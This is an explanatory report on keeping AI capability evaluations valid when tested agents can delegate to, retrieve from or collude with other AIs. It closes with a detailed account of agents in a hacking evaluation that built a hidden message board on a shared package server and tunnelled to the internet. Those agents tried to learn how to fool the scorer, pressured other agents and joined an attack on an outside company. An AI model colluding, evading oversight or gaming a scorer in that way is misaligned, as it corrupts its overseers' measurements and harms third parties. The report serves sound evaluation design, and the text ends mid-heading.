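# Designing capability evaluations that stay valid when the tested AI can consult other AIs

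## What a capability evaluation measures, and how help from other AIs changes it

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks whose score people use as evidence of what an AI system can do. Developers use these scores to track progress between models and decide what safeguards a new model needs, customers use them to choose between products, and government bodies use them to judge risks. They all assume that the tested system did the work itself. That was fairly safe to assume when a language model answered each question in one go, with nothing to consult. Current systems can work for hours, search the web, write and run programs, and start other AI systems to help them. If one of those other systems supplies part of an answer, the score can correctly reflect the quality of the answer but misrepresent the tested system's own ability.

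### How an agent evaluation runs

The more demanding evaluations test agents. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a large language model combined with software scaffolding, such as tools, memory and communication protocols. In a task like those in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, the evaluator places a code repository with a reported bug and an instruction to fix it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The model only takes in and produces text. The surrounding software, called a harness or scaffold, sends the instruction to the model, runs any command in the model's reply, feeds the output back, and repeats this until the model stops or the budget runs out.

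Each such attempt is called a run, and the harness saves a transcript of it that includes the messages, the tool calls, the tools' output and, where available, the model's written reasoning. A scorer then checks the result. In SWE-bench Verified, the scorer is a program that runs the repository's tests, and a fix passes only if the tests that failed before now succeed and the others still do. In other evaluations, the scorer may be a person, or another language model working from a list of criteria.

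Scorers often check the end state of the sandbox and ignore what the agent claims. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may say it has booked a flight, but the scorer checks whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the steps it took in most cases, because agents regularly find good solutions that nobody foresaw. However, a scorer that inspects only the finished product cannot show whether the tested agent or another AI made it.

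Output varies from run to run, so evaluators run each task several times, and the score depends heavily on how they combine the results. If an agent succeeds in 75% of runs, the chance that three runs all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

The harness and the scorer also affect the result. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the grading and the task descriptions. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it ran in a less restrictive harness. An evaluation therefore tests the model together with its tools and surrounding software. "Tested system" here means that combination.

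### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Validity concerns whether a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) recounts a century of disagreement about the term among specialists in educational testing. Their professional standards now define it as the "degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. Messick had already argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself. Kane added in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that more ambitious claims need more support.

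Accountancy exams show how outside help changes what a score measures. Since March 2026 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has held its scheduled exams in exam centres, except in countries that have none. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* cite the security of remote exams "as technology evolves"; City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears* identifies the technology as AI tools. Suppose two candidates answer the same questions, one in a supervised hall and the other at home with a chatbot open, and the same examiner gives both a score of 80. The score from the hall is good evidence that the candidate knows accounting, while the score from home is evidence only that the candidate and the chatbot can answer the questions together.

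Kane treats validation as an argument with several links. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) summarises them: from the observed performance to a score, from the score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance in the real domain, and from that to a decision. Any link can fail. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audited 25 public tasks from the software benchmark APEX-SWE and found that the first link failed in 13 of them, because a submission could corrupt the source data and still pass every test. Help from another AI usually leaves the first link sound, since a bug fixed with help is still fixed. It damages the later links, because the helper may be absent, or may be a different system, when the tested system is put to use.

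*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns Kane's approach into a procedure for machine-learning benchmarks. The evaluator writes down the intended inference, then the conditions under which it holds. One such condition would be that the tested system had no help beyond what the rules allow.

Messick's name for what happens when that condition fails is construct-irrelevant easiness: something other than the ability in question makes the task easier for some test-takers, as when a few of them already know the passage in a reading test. Peh and colleagues, who study tests in which people may use an AI, call copying the AI's answer an unusually powerful source of it, and their arithmetic carries over to an AI that has a helper. Say that a tested system solves a fraction F of the tasks by itself and takes the rest to a helper, which succeeds on a fraction c of those. The score is then

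P = c + (1 − c)F.

With a helper at c = 0.7, a system that solves 20% of tasks alone scores 76%, and a system that solves 40% alone scores 82%. The second system solves twice as many tasks alone but scores only six points higher. Peh and colleagues show that a floor of this kind multiplies the information a task carries about the test-taker by 1 − c/P, where P is the test-taker's success rate with help. For the weaker system that factor is about 0.08, so the evaluator would need nearly thirteen times as many tasks to measure the system's own ability with the same precision.

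Help from other AIs is not a fault in itself. Messick warned that what counts as irrelevant is contentious and depends on the ability one claims to measure. A buyer who wants to know what a product can do with all its features on should let it use them. It is therefore useful to distinguish permitted help, which the evaluation's written rules allow, from unpermitted help, which is everything else. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating along similar lines, as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that subverts the measurement. NIST's *Background* to their work adds that what counts as cheating depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. Evaluators therefore don't have to settle the hard question of whether the model "knew" it was breaking a rule, since the score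 can mislead either way.

### Delegation, retrieval and collusion

A helper is any other AI that contributes to an answer. Its work can enter a score by delegation, by retrieval or by collusion.

Delegation means handing part of a task to a helper during the run, as when a coding agent starts eight subagents and gives each one a module to write. Delegation is now common. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol working alone with the same model leading a team. The lead agent delegated in every team run, starting a median of 7 to 10 subagents. Sometimes a product setting is enough to cause delegation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "ultra" mode with built-in subagent orchestration, which *AutoSwarm* (2026) used as a comparison.

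Retrieval means looking up material on the web or in files during the run. For example, an agent might find a solution that another model wrote and somebody posted online. The material may include the test's answers. The model that produced it need not be running at the time or have left it on purpose. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the log of past changes to the code) that earlier runs had left in the environment.

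Collusion means cooperation, whatever the motive, between AI systems that the evaluation assumes are working separately. For example, two copies of a model taking the same test might swap partial results through a folder that both can write to. Such cooperation is a practical concern. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, investigated an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack over an unsanctioned message board.

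The same helper can arrive by any of these routes. A copy of the tested model is a delegate if the lead agent starts it, a source for retrieval if it ran earlier and left files behind, and a colluder if it is taking the test in a parallel run. The helper's model also matters, whatever the route. A subagent may run on the tested model or a different one. A different model can add knowledge that the tested model lacks, but it can also worsen the result. In the subagent comparison, teams with weaker subagents performed worse than the single agent and cost more.

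Parallel copies of one model add attempts but no new knowledge. If a model solves a task in 30% of runs, at least one of five independent copies will succeed about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). A system that can recognise the successful copy will therefore score about 83% on a single run. The actual score will usually be lower, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same things. Reid and colleagues list these shared failures among the main ways groups of agents go wrong.

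Measured gains are often smaller. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0 as a single agent and 93.3 as a multi-agent system. In the subagent comparison, same-model teams cost several times as much as the single agent for a small gain in final score. In both cases, the evaluator knew about the help and could report scores with and without it. An evaluator who doesn't know about the help can't tell how much it raised the score.

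### Control, provenance and replication

To rule out unpermitted help, or at least detect it, the evaluator needs control of the test environment, a record of where each output came from, and results that hold up when the evaluation is repeated.

Controlling the environment means deciding which websites, files, models and other runs a given run can reach. It is the main guard against retrieval, and separating runs from one another also removes most opportunities for collusion. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* now include running coding evaluations fully offline. But the same practices still allow package installation and some approved domains in cybersecurity evaluations, because honest work on those tasks needs them, and the evaluator has to monitor all of this access. Controlling the environment also does little to prevent delegation on the developer's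 side, because the harness must be able to reach the model and the evaluator does not control what happens at the other end of that connection.

That gap is why evaluators need provenance, meaning evidence of which system and which sources produced an output. Provenance mainly guards against undeclared delegation, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a case where it mattered even though no model misbehaved. When a prompt to Claude Fable 5 triggered a flag, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. Claude Code, a harness that some evaluators used, recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. To score Fable 5 alone, evaluators had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

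Even a good log can record which model wrote a line without showing where the idea came from, and a hint read from a shared file looks much like any other tool output. Evaluators who know that a helper took part still don't know what the tested system would have scored without it.

Replication means obtaining the result again under stated conditions, on the same or equivalent tasks. It is most directly useful against collusion, because a partner that happened to be running during the first test is absent when the evaluator repeats the test in isolation. Evaluators do have to write the conditions down. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified gave no clear preferred configuration, and CAISI learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that it had been running the benchmark with internet access while they ran it without. Replication is poor at detecting help that recurs. A harness that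 always starts subagents, or an answer that stays on a public website, will produce the same inflated score every time, and the matching scores will look like confirmation.

The git history case shows how the three depend on each other. Cutting off the internet would not have helped, because the earlier runs' work was already inside the environment. Repeating the test in the uncleaned environment would have reproduced the advantage. A transcript can reveal the command that read the history, and the evaluator needs that evidence to know to start each run from a clean copy and measure again.

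### Two settings where hidden help matters most

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests an AI for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone build a biological weapon. Developers use the results when deciding on release and safeguards, so Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists the evaluations done under the company's safety policy among the model's pre-deployment tests.

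A model organism is a model that researchers have given a hidden property so that they can test methods for finding it. For example, the model might tend to sandbag (deliberately perform below its ability on an evaluation) or to take help from another AI without disclosing it.

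## Stating the claim: the model alone, the model with help, or the whole system

An evaluator has to choose which claim to test before choosing the test conditions, because people who ask whether an AI can repair software may want to know different things. A researcher comparing two models wants to know what each can do by itself, so the evaluator tests them without helpers. A company that already pays for some coding agents wants to know whether one more would solve tasks that the others can't, so the evaluator tests those agents with and without the new model. A customer wants to know how often the finished product, with every model inside it, will fix the bug, so the evaluator tests the product exactly as sold.

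Evaluators often leave this choice unstated. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, point out that reading a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what being capable means, and that most AI evaluations leave the theory implicit. This can hide the fact that people are using the same word for different systems. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, observes that developers and customers both talk about "the model", but the version the customer uses may come with search tools, extra software and a human reviewer that were not part of what the developer tested. Reynolds cites companies that advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because of how the tools were built. Researchers later tested the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

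### From the score to the decision

The steps in Kane's chain are usually called scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Suppose a coding agent passes the tests on 70 of 100 bug reports, and a company then lets it repair bugs unsupervised. The company assumes, in the same order, that the 70 passes are real repairs, that the agent would do about as well on similar bug reports, that the company's own bugs resemble those in the test, and that a 70% success rate is good enough to drop supervision.

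Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, show how to write down such a chain. Their example is a workplace assessment tool that supervisors use to judge exercise physiology students, based on what they observe across a clinical placement. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which each step has a datum, a claim, a warrant that justifies inferring the claim from the datum, and a rebuttal that lists the conditions under which the inference fails. The claim of one step becomes the datum of the next. For the coding agent, the datum might be "it passed 70 tasks" and the claim "it can repair bugs of this kind". The warrant is that an agent can pass only by working out the repair itself, and the rebuttal is that another AI wrote the repair.

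Kane offered the four steps as examples, not a checklist. Raymond and colleagues describe how language testers routinely add an explanation step between generalisation and extrapolation, to check that the ability they meant to test accounts for the scores. AI evaluators should add it too, because it is the step that unpermitted help damages most directly.

| Step | What the evaluator assumes | How a helper can break it |
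|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The scorer marks the work correctly | Rarely, unless the helper tampers with the scorer |
| Generalisation | Similar tasks would give a similar score | The helper is absent or different next time |
| Explanation | The tested system's ability produced the score | The helper supplied the ability |
| Extrapolation | Real work resembles the test | Users lack the helper, or have a better one |
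| Decision | The expected performance justifies the action | The decision-maker credits the wrong system |

Strong evidence for one of Kane's four steps does not make up for weakness in another. For example, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses the steps to audit the benchmark scores behind its price index for AI services. Extrapolation passed because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models and tracked two outside measures. But scoring failed because six of the nine benchmarks it could test worked differently for models released in different years.

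Reynolds adds that two sound steps may not connect. One study might show that a model repairs bugs well by itself, and another that a product with subagents saves a firm time. Both findings can be true without the first supporting the second. An evaluator who wants to connect them has to show that both studies used the same system, tasks and conditions, or supply separate evidence to account for any differences.

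### Whether the tasks can support the claim

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers two of these steps in practical detail. It draws its 43 items from 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI companies use. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, explains the checklist's two central criteria. One is outcome validity, which means that a pass indicates success and is Kane's scoring step. WebArena, a test of using websites, lacked outcome validity on a task about the length of a journey. Its scorer accepted an agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes" when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

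Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. τ-bench, a test of customer service, lacked task validity because an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. The checklist's developers applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven and failures of outcome validity in seven. Flaws can also make a benchmark underestimate agents, as OSWorld, a test of computer use, did by 28 percentage points because of outdated websites.

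A helper breaks the "only if" half of task validity, even if the task itself has no flaw, because an agent without the ability can now solve the task by asking for help. A programming problem that is a valid test of a model in a sealed sandbox can stop being valid when the same model can reach a chatbot. Evaluators therefore have to judge the validity of a task together with the conditions under which it is run.

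Using a well-known benchmark also doesn't settle what its score means. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues (2025), whose work Reynolds summarises, documented weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks and recommended practical ways to build better ones. An evaluator who borrows a "reasoning" benchmark still has to say what counts as reasoning, and whether an answer the tested system got from another model would count.

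### Four quantities

Suppose an evaluator gives the same tasks to the tested model alone, to its helpers alone, and to the model and helpers together. The model alone solves 20%, the helpers alone 50%, and the combination 62%. The fourth quantity comes from a subtraction:

added contribution = success rate together − success rate of the helpers alone = 62 − 50 = 12 percentage points.

A customer buying the whole system can rely on its 62% score. But the helpers would score 50% without the tested model, so the model adds only 12 points. The model scores 20% alone, so someone who mistook the 62% for its own ability would overestimate it threefold. It is also easy to mistake the 42-point difference between those two scores for the model's contribution, when it is what the helpers add.

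The same 12 points can arise in different ways. Perhaps 12% of the tasks are ones the model can solve alone and the helpers can't, and the system simply pools their answers. Or perhaps the helpers can already solve everything the model can, and the extra 12% are tasks that neither could solve alone but that the model made solvable by splitting them into manageable pieces. To tell these cases apart, the evaluator has to compare results task by task.

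The added contribution also depends on which helpers the model consults. If the helpers solve 95% of the tasks alone, no model can add more than 5 points. The contribution can be negative, for instance if the tested model rejects the helpers' correct answers. A contribution of 12 points therefore applies to the model with these particular helpers, so the evaluator has to name them.

"Helpers alone" also needs a definition. If the tested model normally divides up the work, removing it leaves the helpers without instructions. The evaluator could give each helper the whole task and pick one answer by a fixed rule, or could put a standard model in the tested model's place. These methods may give different baselines, and therefore different estimates of the tested model's contribution, so the evaluator should report which one they used.

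A team of agents may score higher than a single agent simply because it uses more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* attributes 80% of the variation in performance on the web-search test BrowseComp to the number of tokens used. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that a team of five copies of Mythos 5 beat a single copy by 7.9 points on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from its compiled form. Each copy had its own limit of one million tokens, so the team could use five times as many. The BrowseComp comparison in the same document is fairer because the total limits were equal. A team of ten, with a million tokens each, scored 4.2 points above a single agent with ten million.

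A difference between two scores is less precise than either score. If the evaluator treats the conditions as independent samples, with 100 tasks per condition the 95% margin of error on the model's 12-point contribution is about 14 points, so the model may have added nothing. With 400 tasks per condition, the margin falls to about 7 points.

### Products that contain several models

Many products already combine several models. Some have a router, a component that sends each request to one of several models, often to save money on easy requests. Others have a lead model that starts subagents. In Anthropic's research feature, Claude Opus 4 led subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic found that this system outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. A product may also have a fallback, a second model that takes over when the main one declines or fails.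 In each case, the product's name does not identify the model that did the work, so evaluators need separate records to check which one did.

Anthropic's launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 shows how much this can matter. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. These classifiers caused the switches to the weaker Opus 4.8 described earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the switches affected under 5% of sessions on average.

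The share was much higher on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials and Opus 4.8 finished them. Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 (the model alone), 82.7% for Opus 4.8 (the helper alone) and 84.3% for Fable 5 (the two together). The added contribution, which is the combined score minus the helper's, is only 1.6 points, even though the model scores highest of the three when nothing interrupts it.

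A buyer also could not have calculated the product's score from the scores of its parts, and would have had to test the product itself. If the interruptions had fallen on typical tasks, and Opus 4.8 had performed on them as it does overall, the combined score would have been about 86.9% (0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7). The actual score was 2.6 points lower. With so few tasks, the gap may be due to chance, but the flagged tasks may also have been harder, or switching models mid-task may have hurt performance.

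Even then, "the product" needs specifying. In Anthropic's apps the fallback was automatic. Through its programming interface the default was a refusal, and developers could switch the fallback on. Independent evaluators made different choices:

- Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback on and published the blended result, 64.9 on its Intelligence Index. About 8% of tasks involved the fallback, most of them science questions.
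- Vals AI, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, published scores both with the fallback answers and with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed by itself, where it passed 22.8%, from those on which Opus 4.8 had taken over, where the pass rate was 17.6%.

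Each of these numbers supports a different claim. The blended score is evidence of what a customer got with the fallback on, and the score that counts refusals as failures is evidence of what a customer got with it off. The 55.56% does not mean that the model knows less science. The score on uninterrupted tasks comes closest to measuring the model alone, but only for subjects that the classifiers let through. None of these scores measures what the model could have done on the flagged tasks, and outside evaluators could not test this because they had no access to Mythos 5.

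A product score also needs a date, because the product can change after release. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the system card because it had changed how one of the safeguards behaved. By September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the successor, Fable 5.1, flagged requests could go to Opus 4.8 or to the newer Opus 5. In that test, the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens, which can't be compared with the earlier 8% because that was a share of tasks.

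### Whether using helpers well counts as ability

Some would say that a model that gets a good answer from its helpers has earned its score. Using helpers well does take skill. Anthropic found that early versions of its research system started 50 subagents for simple queries. When the lead agent told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one researched the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. A model that avoids such mistakes is more useful, but a test that forbids all help won't show the difference.

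Even when the available helpers stay the same, the way a system chooses among them can greatly affect its score. *CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) kept a record of how often each agent in a team succeeded at each kind of task. An agent handed over work only if another agent's record was clearly better, after a penalty for records based on few attempts. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, a team of GPT-4o agents scored 44.2% with this method and 35.4% with the default routing of AutoGen, a common framework for agent teams. A formula in the surrounding software chose the helper, so the 8.8-point gain should be attributed to the software and not to GPT-4o.

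The opposing view is that a score must measure a single model to be useful for comparing models or tracking progress. If the helpers improve from 50% to 60%, the combined score will probably rise even though the tested model hasn't changed. Two models tested with different helpers can't be ranked against each other. Anyone who later uses the model without those helpers will lose part of the measured ability.

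These objections seem to show that the combined score is poor evidence of an ability to delegate, but they don't rule out such an ability. A better test holds the helpers and the budget fixed, changes only the lead model, and scores its delegation decisions separately from the final answer.

In *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for delegation to search tools. They started with real documents and derived a question, its answer and the evidence for it. Then they added misleading documents that a careful reader could reject. For example, for a question about the 2018 version of a carbon-accounting standard, the misleading document describes the 2006 version. They discarded questions that strong models could answer from memory. Because they knew which evidence each question required, they could vary how much of it a model received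 and whether it could search for the rest.

Final accuracy hid opposite faults. When given only part of the evidence, some models answered too early, while others searched a lot but failed to find or combine what they needed. Even when given all the evidence, most models were sensitive to where it appeared in the material.

These results come from tests with search tools, so they don't measure how well a model manages other models. But the same design should work with AI helpers. An evaluator could give the helpers prepared answers, some correct and some plausible but wrong, and include tasks that the lead model can solve unaided. Separate scores would then show whether the model asks for help when it needs it, picks a suitable helper, and rejects bad answers.

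### A written rule on permitted help

Once evaluators have chosen the claim, they should write rules that set the matching test conditions. CAISI found that its own earlier prompts had omitted some rules and stated others too broadly. Its prompt for Cybench, a set of security puzzles, did not tell models that they couldn't look up walkthroughs. Its prompt for CVE-Bench, where agents exploit known software flaws, forbade looking up any further information about the flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download and inspect the target's source code. The new version explicitly allows this and forbids looking up analyses or exploit code through any tool. CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed transcripts.

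The rule therefore needs two parts, one in the evaluation's documentation and one in the prompt. The tested model can't control whether its provider switches models behind the interface, so that condition belongs in the documentation. The prompt should contain only instructions the model can follow. The example below is for a claim about a model that may use copies of itself. For a claim about the model alone, the evaluator would remove the permission to start subagents. For a claim about a whole product, the evaluator would permit everything the product includes at its default settings, and record the version, the date and the means of access. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the claim may also have to cover other AIs that a user could add.

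The documentation might read:

1. This evaluation measures how often Model M, in harness H, repairs the bugs in task set T with no AI help except from copies of itself.
2. Model M may start up to four subagents per run. All of them run the same version of Model M, and their tokens count towards the run's limit of two million.
3. All other help is unpermitted. This includes other models, messages or files from other runs, and published solutions to the tasks.
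4. We access Model M through its programming interface with automatic fallback switched off. If another model answers any request, we report that run separately.

The prompt might read:

> You may start up to four subagents with the tool provided, and you may read the documentation installed in the sandbox. You may not use any other AI system, exchange information with other runs, or look up solutions to this task, through any tool. In your final answer, list each subagent you started and what it contributed. If you break these rules, your attempt will count as a failure.

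## Controlling what the tested system can reach

Written rules on permitted help do not stop an agent from breaking them. In the incident that METR investigated, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the instructions made clear that each agent could use only one specific software flaw, and that solving the test any other way would count as failing. About 1,200 of the agents nevertheless exchanged messages, largely about other ways to solve it. To claim that a model worked alone, an evaluator therefore needs an environment that makes outside help hard to get, and must first find out what the model can reach during a run.

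### Listing the channels

A channel is any route by which information can enter or leave a run. To list the channels, the evaluator can read the configuration (network rules, shared folders, accounts and keys), then log every connection during a few trial runs and look for any that the list lacks. A typical list has six entries:

- The web. Besides leaked answers, it holds other models' work, chatbots that anyone can query, and public pages where an agent can write.
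- Model interfaces. The harness has to call the tested model, but the same key may also give access to the provider's other models. If the harness keeps the key outside the sandbox, programs that the agent writes can't use it.
- Package servers. Programmers install ready-made software from these. Evaluators often run an internal one so that agents don't have to contact public servers.
- Shared caches and credentials. A cache keeps copies of downloaded files to save time. Runs that use the same cache, or log in with the same account, may see traces of one another.
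- Persistent memory. Some products carry notes over from one session to the next. Leftover files can have the same effect, as the git history did in Anthropic's evaluations.
- Other runs. Two runs may share a machine, a results folder or, in a security test, the computer they are attacking. Earlier runs matter as well as parallel ones.

For each entry, the evaluator should write down what a run can read there, what it can leave there for another run, and what the service itself can connect to. The service's own connections are easy to forget. In the July test, OpenAI gave its agents no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package server, which became their main route to the internet.

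### Closing a channel, restricting it, copying it or leaving it open

The evaluator then decides how to treat each channel. They can close it, restrict it to a list of approved destinations, replace it with a recorded copy, or leave it open and write down why. The first three make the test less realistic, because people who use the system later will usually have the web and other tools. In terms of Kane's steps, closing channels makes it safer to conclude that the tested system's own ability produced the score, but less safe to conclude that the system will perform similarly in real work.

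A closed channel is the easiest to check because any connection is a fault. Blocking web access may matter little for ordinary programming tasks, such as those that CAISI runs offline, but it can make a task impossible without anyone noticing. On May 8, 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files in Google Drive while internet access was blocked. Four days later, another agent couldn't reach a protein database file it needed, so it left a note on the package server asking others to upload the file. That note was the first post on what became the agents' message board.

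A list of approved sites lets the agent fetch the documentation and downloads that a task is known to need. It also makes the task less realistic, because people doing real work can't always predict which sites they will need. A programmer with an odd error message, for example, may find the explanation on a forum that no evaluator would have thought to list. An approved site may also accept posts or uploads from anyone, so the evaluator has to check what an agent can write there as well as what it can read.

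To make a recorded copy, the evaluator saves web pages or software packages in advance and serves the same files in every run. If agents can't change the copy, they can't use it to pass messages, and someone repeating the test a year later can use the same files. The agent can't reach anything the evaluator didn't think to save, or pages that need a login or change with each visit. Searching a few thousand saved pages may also be easier than searching the whole web.

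The copy has to serve only saved pages, though. OpenAI's WebCache service gave some runs web content under central controls, but it could also pass requests on to live sites. On May 26, agents used it to write files to an outside platform. Under OpenAI's new rules, high-risk runs may use only a cached web service, and only where a specific workflow needs it. Other runs may fetch live pages with case-by-case approval.

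Leaving a channel open is the most realistic choice, and it may be the only sensible one when the claim is about a finished product that searches the web. The written reason for leaving it open should explain which legitimate work needs the channel, why an allowlist or a saved copy would not be enough, and who will monitor the channel during the runs. But with an open channel, the test's design can no longer rule out help from other AIs, the web will have changed by the time anyone repeats the test, and an agent's mistakes can affect people who have nothing to do with it.

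Take the bug-repair evaluation whose rules let Model M start up to four copies of itself. Its evaluator might decide as follows:

| Channel | Choice | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Closed, with documentation installed in the sandbox | Programmers normally search for error messages |
| Model interface | Restricted to one version of Model M, which only the harness can call | Little, because the claim covers only Model M |
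| Package server | Recorded copy that no run can change | The newest packages are missing |
| Caches and credentials | Closed between runs, with a separate set for each | Little, though installation is slower |
| Persistent memory | Closed, with every run starting from the same clean files | Any benefit from a product's memory disappears |
| Other runs | Closed, except for the run's own subagents | Real projects build on earlier work |

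The subagents need a way to exchange work with the lead agent. The harness can relay and record those messages, which is safer than using a shared folder that agents from another run might find.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident as a failure of measurement

The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must turn a given software flaw into a working attack, and a pass should mean that it did this alone. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox and switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, to measure the most its models could do. But the agents all installed software from the same package server, which did not keep its users' activity separate. Any agent with permission to install a package could also leave a message there.

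Between July 8 and July 13, the roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Either way, the agents were trying to pass without showing the ability the test measures. Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and warn that it made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

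The agents on the board were probably fewer than a tenth of those OpenAI launched, but they were far from a random sample. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly fifty times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. A pass on one of those 198 tasks would have looked like a large gain in ability, but it would also have been the kind of pass most likely to depend on other agents' work.

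Many of the unsolved tasks may have been impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% of tasks that nobody had solved. The estimate may be too high, or models may have passed some of these tasks by an unintended route, which OpenAI's scorer did not check for.

OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had a higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it finishes. Evaluators raise this setting to measure a model's full ability, but the runs that should have given the best evidence of that ability were also the most likely to contain other agents' work. A graph of success against reasoning effort would therefore have mixed the effect of more thinking with the effect of more help.

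Working together could also lower scores. Some agents risked ruining their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others, and some crashed or ended their own runs this way. Some also looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer for such experiments. An evaluator who counted those runs as ordinary failures would underestimate what the agents could do alone.

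Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks without solving it, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those answers. The agents did not rely on this because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so only this mistaken belief kept the agents from a perfect score. It is unclear how much the incident changed the actual scores, because Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at the agents' final submissions and could not establish why many runs stopped at the same moment on July 12.

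### The early signals and OpenAI's changes

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before July. Agents first wrote a file to the package server on April 20 and posted their first message on May 12. By May 26 they were using the server to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym evaluation in which agents were using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' traffic brought the server down.

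The staff who handled the June alert were presumably asking whether the activity threatened OpenAI's systems. An evaluator would have had a simpler reason to stop, because once agents in the same evaluation share a message board, their scores no longer measure what each can do alone, even if every message is harmless. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board, or how significant the agents' communication was, when they dealt with the outage.

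OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 5 and 6, erasing the messages, and stopped giving new runs a shared login. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had set up a new board. Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that training had in rare cases reinforced the habit of improvising such channels, which rebuilding the server could not undo.

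Files left on the server by earlier agents also caused trouble on July 19, when agents running a different internal model found and reused them. An alert that day led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, and on July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running at all.

OpenAI has since removed the package server from this research environment. It is limiting outgoing connections to approved destinations, and it blocks high-risk runs from the internet entirely, even through another service. Those runs now have two layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the wider computer cluster, so if one fails, the other should still work. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the remaining shared services and extending its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and evaluation runs. It says the current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached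 Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after it knew what to look for, though it may well be right.

### Messages on a public wiki

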